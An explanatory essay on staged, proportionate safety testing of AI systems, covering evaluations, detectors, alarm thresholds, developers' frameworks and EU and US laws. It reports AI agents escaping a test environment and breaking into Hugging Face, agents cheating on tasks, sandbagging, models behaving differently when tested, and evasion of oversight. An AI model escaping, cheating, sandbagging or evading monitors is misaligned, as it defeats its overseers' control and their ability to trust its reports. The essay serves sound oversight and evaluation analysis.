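# Staged, proportionate safety checks on AI systems, and how to show that a check works before relying on it

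## What a safety check is and what it means for one to work

A safety check on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any test, detector or review whose result determines how people may develop, release or use that system. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, or agents, which are language models that can use tools to run code, search the web or operate other software. The companies that build these systems do much of the checking. Independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do some of the rest.

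Developers and regulators usually arrange checks in stages. They run cheap tests often, and a worrying result triggers a slower assessment by experts. This follows the principle of proportionality, which holds that the burden of a check should match the likelihood and severity of the harm it guards against. Staging is a reasonable way to spend limited time and money, but it depends on the cheap tests being reliable, because a dangerous system that they miss never reaches the expert assessment.

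### Why developers came to depend on tests

A language model's abilities form during training rather than being programmed line by line, and developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that new capabilities at the research frontier are "often unforeseen by their developers". They gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when a prompt led it to reason in steps.

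Test designers can also underestimate what a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

If developers find out what they have built by testing it, it makes sense to tie precautions to test results, and several companies have done so since 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, recounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, both published criteria in 2023 for judging when a model poses unacceptable risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. According to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Anthropic's policy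 by late 2024 was to delay releasing a model that came close in testing to certain capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until the company could contain the risk. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, calls such rules "evaluation gates".

### Capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and detectors

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do at its best. In one such evaluation, Zero Energy, the model starts with a computer attached to the network and no login credentials. Its only objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research domain, and the testers count how often it succeeds. They also try to bring out the model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. Elicitation matters because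 a determined criminal would make the same effort. Mint describes a session in which an Anthropic tester launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each with instructions to hack into a simulated target.

An alignment evaluation tests what a system tends to do, and in particular whether it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. For example, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats to complete them. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. This measures how often the model cheats on such tasks, not how well it could cheat if it tried.

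*When can we trust model evaluations?* distinguishes capability evaluations, which show whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which show when it would try. The essay also gives a deliberately simplified scheme for using the two together. If capability evaluations give confidence that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may train it. If the model might be able to, the developer also needs alignment evaluations.

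According to the essay, alignment evaluations are harder to trust than capability evaluations. If a model is hiding an ability, testers can train it directly on the task, which tends to end the pretence. This doesn't work for a model that hides a bad tendency, because once a model has been trained to do something, its behaviour no longer shows what it would have done by default. The argument depends on assumptions about how cleverly a model could resist its own training, but it does seem easier to expose a hidden skill than a hidden motive.

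A detector flags particular inputs, outputs, actions or models as dangerous. An email spam filter is a familiar example. In AI safety, a detector might be a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that scans each message to a chatbot and flags requests for help with a weapon. Evaluations normally inform a judgement about a whole model, whereas most detectors check one message or action at a time while the model is running, so their mistakes accumulate with use.

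### Relying on a check

Relying on a check means basing a decision on its result. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when internal evaluations suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. If those evaluations overstated the danger, OpenAI lost some time by pausing.

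When a company releases a model because its tests found no problems, other people bear the consequences if the tests were poor. Shevlane and colleagues list among the limitations of evaluation that too much faith in results could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models.

Before relying on a check, people need to know both what it found and whether it would have found the danger if the danger had been there. A smoke alarm's silence over a year is reassuring only if its battery works, which you can find out by pressing the test button but not by waiting another year.

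GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network. On its own, that failure would have meant little, because AISI had planted no route into the network and nobody could be sure one existed until some model got in. A test that no model can pass gives the same result for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded, which proved that the test could detect a capable attacker and made Sol's failure more informative. The results still did not establish the limit of what Sol could do. AISI acknowledged that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve results on the test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

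The power of a statistical test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of the standard task sets that researchers use to score the safety of AI agents, openly reports its own power. With 18 models to compare, it had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation (0.4, where 1 is a perfect match). A reader who learned only that the audit had found no correlation would not know that it would probably have missed one of that size.

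Sometimes no practical test has enough power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a result of this kind for tests that count how often attempts to provoke harmful behaviour succeed. If the true rate of harm is below a certain level, which depends partly on how many trials the tester can run, a count of zero is not informative evidence of safety. The proof assumes that the trials are roughly independent.

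Detectors can be tested more directly, by running them on a danger known to be real. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one incident, which OpenAI had already studied before the replay.

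### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

Any check that ends in a flag or no flag has four possible outcomes.

| | The check raises a flag | The check raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The case is dangerous** | Hit | Miss |
| **The case is harmless** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the check flags (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check flags (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes). It is easy to improve either number by making the other worse. A detector that flags everything and a detector that flags nothing are both useless, even though the first has perfect sensitivity and the second never raises a false alarm.

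The base rate is the proportion of dangerous cases among everything the check examines. It does not affect sensitivity or the false-positive rate, since each is calculated from only one row of the table, but it does affect how likely a flagged case is to be dangerous. When dangerous cases are very rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. Investigating a false alarm exposes it, but a miss looks exactly like a correct pass until harm occurs or somebody checks again. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system flags activity broadly, accepting some false alarms to reduce misses, and the company sends a random 5 percent of the activity that passes this layer for further review. Without a sample like this, a company could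 count its detector's hits without knowing its sensitivity.

The table is harder to fill in for evaluations than for detectors. A team with a detector can assemble thousands of dangerous requests and count how many the detector flags. A team with a capability evaluation has a small number of advanced models and does not know in advance which of them belong in the top row, since that is what the evaluation is meant to find out. Grey and Segerie observe that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot definitively prove that the model lacks it. AISI therefore presented its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

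### Three ways a check can fail

A check can measure the wrong thing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is a different task from picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many tests of a model's knowledge are multiple-choice. In biology, she argues, a model that can spot errors testers have added to a published laboratory protocol has not shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment, which is the skill that would matter to a would-be weapon maker. Alignment evaluations are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Shevlane and colleagues consider an agent that says it does not object to being shut down. That statement is no evidence of how the agent would behave if it had a genuine opportunity to preserve itself.

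A check can also measure the right thing and still miss what it should catch. The testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, the model may have deliberately underperformed (called sandbagging), or the failure may be rare. Researchers have shown that language models can be made to sandbag. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every situation it might encounter, that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

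Finally, a result can be correct in the test and fail to carry over to real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar situations drawn from records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect models to behave better when tested. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, the test ranked the models fairly well but was a poor measure of how often any of them would ignore a warning in real use.

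Zero Energy may also be too pessimistic. The simulated company had no human security team watching for intruders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Evaluators worry more about the opposite error, in which a model recognises a test and behaves well to pass it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

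Showing that a check works means answering all three worries, and success on one does not make up for failure on another. A detector might catch every example in a well-chosen laboratory collection but miss requests from real users, who phrase them differently. A test might use realistic tasks but be too short to catch a failure that happens once in ten thousand runs. The answers can also go out of date, because newer models are better at spotting the artificial features of a test. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

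## Cheap early tests, alarm thresholds and deeper assessment

Staged testing means that AI developers don't need weeks of expert work on every new version of a model. In the first of five stages, a change in the model triggers testing. Second, the developer runs quick tests. Third, it compares the results with an alarm threshold, which is set some way below the danger threshold (the level of ability at which the company's own rules require strong safeguards). Fourth, if the model reaches the alarm threshold, experts assess it in depth. Fifth, the developer responds, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying the release.

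| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | News of a change, such as a new model or wider access | A decision to test | The rules overlook the change that matters |
| Cheap tests | The model, with suitable prompts and tools | Scores on automated tasks | The scores do not track the danger |
| Alarm threshold | The scores, sometimes with expert opinion | Alarm or no alarm | The alarm sits too close to the danger |
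| In-depth assessment | A model that set off the alarm | A judgement of how near the danger is | The experts start too late or cannot agree |
| Response | The experts' judgement | Safeguards, a delay or a revised alarm | Nobody has built the safeguards yet |

### What triggers a test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, requires a full assessment of each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. A frontier model is roughly one that comes close to or beats the company's best. Google can make an exception for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

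Companies keep training their models after that to make them more useful. This post-training can add abilities, so Google does a quicker check at the end of a post-training run to see whether the model has become materially more capable. The check uses facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is sensible because if it compared each version only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large one without the check detecting it.

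General benchmarks are a weak guide to particular dangers, though. Further training on computer code could make a model much better at breaking into networks while barely changing its general knowledge score. Google may add light versions of its danger tests at this point, which would help, but the framework does not require them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers more kinds of change. Its rules apply to every frontier model that the company plans to release and to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. They also apply when OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers train it further, and when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. This last condition is somewhat circular, because someone has to test a minor update to discover that its gain is unexpectedly large.

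A check before release comes too late for some dangers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published four months later, describes a safety review before each expansion of access, from sealed research systems to employees, and then to the public.

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy used numerical triggers. The company made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it improved on automated tests in risky subjects by an amount that would normally take four times as much computing power, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had built up. The six-month rule covered a case that release-based triggers miss, because an existing model can become more dangerous as people discover better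 prompts and tools for it.

The right interval between tests is not obvious. Anthropic (2026) recounts that its policy originally required tests every three months, and that the company finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". More careful tests should miss less, but a longer interval also gives a model more time to improve before the next test.

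### What the cheap tests can show

OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers. These are automated tests of abilities that stand in for a dangerous one. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can provide critical and sensitive information about each stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. The company decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a danger threshold.

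A cheap test works best when it measures something that the danger requires. For example, a child must be able to reach a door handle to open the door, but must also be strong enough to turn it. OpenAI recognises this limit in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties. Some of its tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

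Anthropic built some of its earlier tests on the same principle. It made "yellow-line" tests easier to pass than the "red-line" tests for the dangerous ability itself. A model passes by succeeding at a hazardous task, so an easier test gives an earlier warning. It also gives more false alarms, which the experts can correct at the next stage.

An easy test stops being useful once every new model passes it, because experts then have to assess them all. Anthropic ran into a related problem with its threshold for AI that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As well as making that judgement, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every future model clearly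 more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's expert stage, which it calls a "deep dive", can include attacks by specialist testers, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, contrasts these rigorous, less frequent studies with the cheap automated tests.

OpenAI also wants deep dives to validate the scalable evaluations, which requires experts to examine some models that scored below the alarm threshold. Examining only models that set off the alarm would reveal false alarms but no misses. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether to do this, and it may recommend no further action when a model's scores stay below the chosen levels.

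### From the alarm to a response

Google calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it would help people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

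When a model sets off this alarm, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable after a false alarm, since people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off. But it also lets a company respond to a warning by changing the threshold, and an outsider would need to see the company's reasons to know whether the change was justified.

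On 17 April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels below some of its Critical Capability Levels. A tracked level marks a danger that is "significant" rather than "severe" and calls for its own, proportionate safeguards. It differs from an alert threshold, which warns that a severe danger may be near. Google has defined one tracked level for weapons of mass destruction and another for stealth, but none yet for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model reaches the stealth level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. From then on Google reassesses the risk periodically. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds protections such as monitoring the reasoning that the model writes out as it works.

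OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development as well. High can therefore serve as an early warning of Critical, and OpenAI describes it this way for AI that improves AI. At the High level, the company wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that it will need at the Critical level.

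The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them in 2025 because they played no part in its practical decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, defends them as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models were. I find this hard to dismiss, because an outsider who learns only that a model is below High cannot tell how close it is to High.

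OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* partly restores the scale, with three tiers for cyberattacks. The lowest tier includes models that offer no more help than public sources do.

After the early tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

At the last stage, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that the Astra model might already have done so. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

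In the meantime, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra met the new security requirements and went ahead, while much of the rest waited for a move to safer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded from further evaluations that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The alarm came before release and the in-depth assessment confirmed it, but OpenAI had to work out much of its response after the alarm.

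### How far below the danger an alarm must sit

A model could cross the alarm threshold the day after a round of tests. Nobody would notice until the next round, and the developer would then need time to assess the model and prepare safeguards, while its models kept improving. The alarm threshold must be far enough below the danger threshold to cover all of this improvement, with some extra room for measurement error.

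Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ability doubles every four months, tests run every six months, and safeguards take two months to prepare. Eight months can then pass between the crossing and the response. That is enough for two doublings, so ability can grow fourfold, and the alarm belongs at a quarter of the danger level or lower. If a model's true ability may also be 1.5 times what the tests measure, the alarm belongs at a sixth. The general formula is:

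margin = 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time) × measurement error

The margin is sensitive to each of these numbers, as some variations on the same illustration show (leaving out measurement error).

| Illustrative case | Time from crossing to response | Growth in ability |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 8 months | 4 times |
| Tests run every three months | 5 months | 2.4 times |
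| One round of tests misses the model | 14 months | 11 times |
| Ability doubles every two months | 8 months | 16 times |

If each round has an 80 percent chance of detecting a model above the alarm threshold, the first round will miss it one time in five. Two rounds in a row will miss it one time in 25, and in that case ability will have grown 32-fold by the time safeguards are ready. The one-in-25 figure assumes that the rounds are independent, which may be too optimistic, because a test with a blind spot will probably still have it six months later. But a model that keeps improving should become easier to detect.

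*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that tracks dangerous capabilities over time and compares them with what testing reveals. In the paper's simulations, testing fails either by giving a biased estimate of the danger or by detecting too late that AI has crossed a threshold. The paper attributes these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between AI companies. Because the work is theoretical, it can show why detection rates matter, but it does not measure the rates real tests achieve.

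Real developers have to estimate every number in the formula, and the growth rate can change. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If ability in the illustration also began to double twice as fast, an alarm set at a quarter of the danger level would have to be set at a sixteenth instead.

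Response times are uncertain too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and moved over 100 more employees to safety projects. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to keep its response short, which is the competitive pressure that Bova and colleagues worry about.

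Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Allowing for fourfold growth between tests, this left a factor of 1.5 for growth during testing. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

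Google does not publish a figure for the buffer between its alert thresholds and the critical levels. It describes the thresholds as "marginally earlier" and says that it may test more often or adjust them if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Either step would help, but the framework does not commit Google to either. Outsiders also cannot tell from the framework whether the present buffer is large enough.

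The formula also works only on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, because it uses a quarter of the danger level. A model that answers 20 percent of questions correctly is not a quarter as dangerous as one that answers 80 percent. It may be easier to state the margin in time. In the original example, the alarm should go off at least eight months before the developer expects a model to become dangerous. If the tests run on schedule, this will leave the two months that the safeguards need.

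 That requires a forecast.

### What Anthropic put in place of its triggers

Anthropic's latest rules allow for forecasts. Until 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI.

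Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this structure with two kinds of public document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports assess the overall risk from its models. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic also no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations if other developers do not, because it believes the least careful developers could set the pace if a careful one paused.

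This makes the policy less predictable. Readers of the old version could see roughly what would trigger the next full assessment. A Risk Report may give a fuller picture, but it is harder to know beforehand which result would change the company's plans. However, the old numbers were more precise than Anthropic's tests could justify. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI that automates research, with less demanding safeguards.

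Forecasts now matter most for that threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research is heading.

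A model reaches Google's comparable threshold when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has already become substantially faster. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes both an early sign, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, and a late one, progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. A late sign is easier to verify, but by then the acceleration is under way. Forecasts leave more time to prepare, although outsiders will find them hard to check. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on the company's pace of development, partly for commercial reasons, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat.

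### Whether weaker abilities come first

All these regimes assume that a weaker, detectable ability appears before the dangerous one. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, propose a reporting system based on this assumption. They would break each dangerous capability down into precursors, which are lesser abilities on the way to it, and group these into zones by how close they are to the danger. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they found it in their own tests, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more tightly as models moved into zones closer to the danger.

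Unlike a single alarm, a series of warnings shows how fast models are advancing. If models pass through two zones in the time the developer expected them to take for one, the developer knows that its margin is too small.

For long, multi-step tasks, the assumption is plausible. OpenAI's High level for hacking includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its Critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is hard to imagine a model that could do the second but not the first.

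Even so, a badly designed test can hide the warning. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 70 percent per step it will complete the task about 3 percent of the time, and at 90 percent about 35 percent. The model's skill at each step has improved steadily, but someone who counts only completed tasks will see almost no progress and then a leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in language models' abilities come from this kind of scoring, and that the improvement looks gradual when the scoring gives partial credit.

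The remedy is to score each step separately. Harm can still arrive suddenly when the underlying skill has grown smoothly, because a criminal who needs all ten steps gets little help from a model that usually fails at least one and a great deal from a model that usually completes them all. That is a good reason to base the alarm on the steps rather than on the finished attack.

Some abilities may arrive without useful warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", whereas in 2024 the company had found smooth improvement reassuring. A new way of using a model can also reveal an existing ability, as step-by-step prompting did with GPT-3. Finally, precursors usually come from an analysis of the steps people would take to carry out an attack, and a model might find a route that skips those steps.

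Precursors are least reliable as a warning of deception. A model that could hide its abilities might do badly on the early tests on purpose, so its low scores would be weaker evidence of low ability as it became stronger. OpenAI plans to find ways to bring out the hidden ability, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Under the second option, OpenAI would stop relying on the precursor measurement and treat the model as if it had already crossed the alarm threshold.

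Developers can take the same approach to any ability that might appear faster than they could respond. OpenAI's framework already allows for part of this, since the company will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If building the safeguards would take longer than the likely warning time, the developer has to start before any warning.

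## Matching the burden of checking to the risk

A developer that prepared fully for every imaginable danger would never release anything. As a working rule, proportionality compares the cost of a check with the harm that the check is likely to prevent. A check is then worth doing when

likelihood of harm × severity of harm × sensitivity of the check > cost of the check

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. If catching the danger means preventing it, a check that would catch it 80 percent of the time is worth up to $800,000, and one that would catch it only 10 percent of the time is worth up to $100,000. A developer that has never tried its check on a known danger doesn't know which figure applies, so it can't tell whether the burden of the check is proportionate.

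The formula treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain small loss, although people can recover from the small loss and perhaps not from the enormous one. It also leaves out who bears the loss. Most of the damage would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will check too little, which is a good reason to write the rule into law.

### Lighter and fuller checks in the EU's Code of Practice

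The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over a model. Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Under one of the opening principles of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the depth of scrutiny and the amount of paperwork should depend on the risk at each point in a model's life.

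The lighter kind of check is a quick evaluation, often automated, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training, a new group of users or a new tool for the model. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards of rigour. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate more widely or deeply, or run the full process.

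A developer must complete the full process before putting a model on the EU market, and again if something seriously weakens its case that the risk is acceptable. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The decision must include a safety margin in case testing didn't bring out the model's full abilities, those abilities later improve, or people get around the safeguards. This margin is similar to the gap between an alarm threshold and a danger threshold, but the Code doesn't specify a size for it.

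The appendices in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* show how much more demanding the full process is. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough time for most evaluations. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found none.

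The Code also varies how often and how quickly developers report, depending on the risk. Developers normally update their reports on their most capable models every six months. A developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The short deadline for infrastructure makes sense if the aim is to stop harm from spreading. An appendix to the Code lists speed, reach and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk.

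Small companies can write less detailed reports and give one board member the oversight work that a larger company would give to a committee. They still have to evaluate their models, but they can ask the EU's AI Office for help.

### Relief for a model that resembles a safe one

A developer can also avoid some of the work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

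If the model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't need to use independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model meets them for every systemic risk, the developer doesn't need to make the six-monthly updates either.

Generic drug makers get similar relief, since they can skip the large clinical trials if they show that their product matches an approved drug. But a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas two AI models with the same scores may have learned quite different things, and light benchmarks might not reveal the difference.

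The reference model may also have had less scrutiny than one would expect. It can qualify without completing the full process if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and the developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception probably adds little risk in practice, because models from before July 2025 are weak by the standards of late 2026 and have been tested by long public use. A new model that is no more capable than they are is unlikely to be the most dangerous one on the market.

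If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Six months seems long if the model lost its status because of a newly discovered danger, since the newer model may have the same problem.

### Which developers the laws cover

Before anyone has tested a model, lawmakers have to decide who must carry out safety checks. The EU's AI Act bases this on the computing power used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combine computing power with the developer's revenue.

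| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
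| **Status in late November 2026** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer above the law's computing threshold to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only those also above its revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The computing threshold covers later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot escape the extra duties by putting its research in a small subsidiary.

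About five to eight companies fall under SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same thresholds but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, whereas California gives them 15 days. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

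### Computing power, capability and revenue as stand-ins for risk

A coverage threshold is itself a test that takes little effort to apply, and it can miss dangerous developers or catch harmless ones. Computing power is a useful measure for the threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins. It is also somewhat related to danger, since models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

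The connection weakens as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year (an invented rate), and a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today. After one year, it would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, below the American thresholds. After three years, it would take about 7 × 10^24, below the European one too, and would be just as dangerous. A training threshold also misses abilities that come from better tools or from letting a model work on a problem for longer.

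The same threshold can cover too many models as ordinary developers use more computing power. The chairs who led the Code's drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the European Commission to consider raising the threshold, using other measures such as capability, or letting developers contest the presumption quickly.

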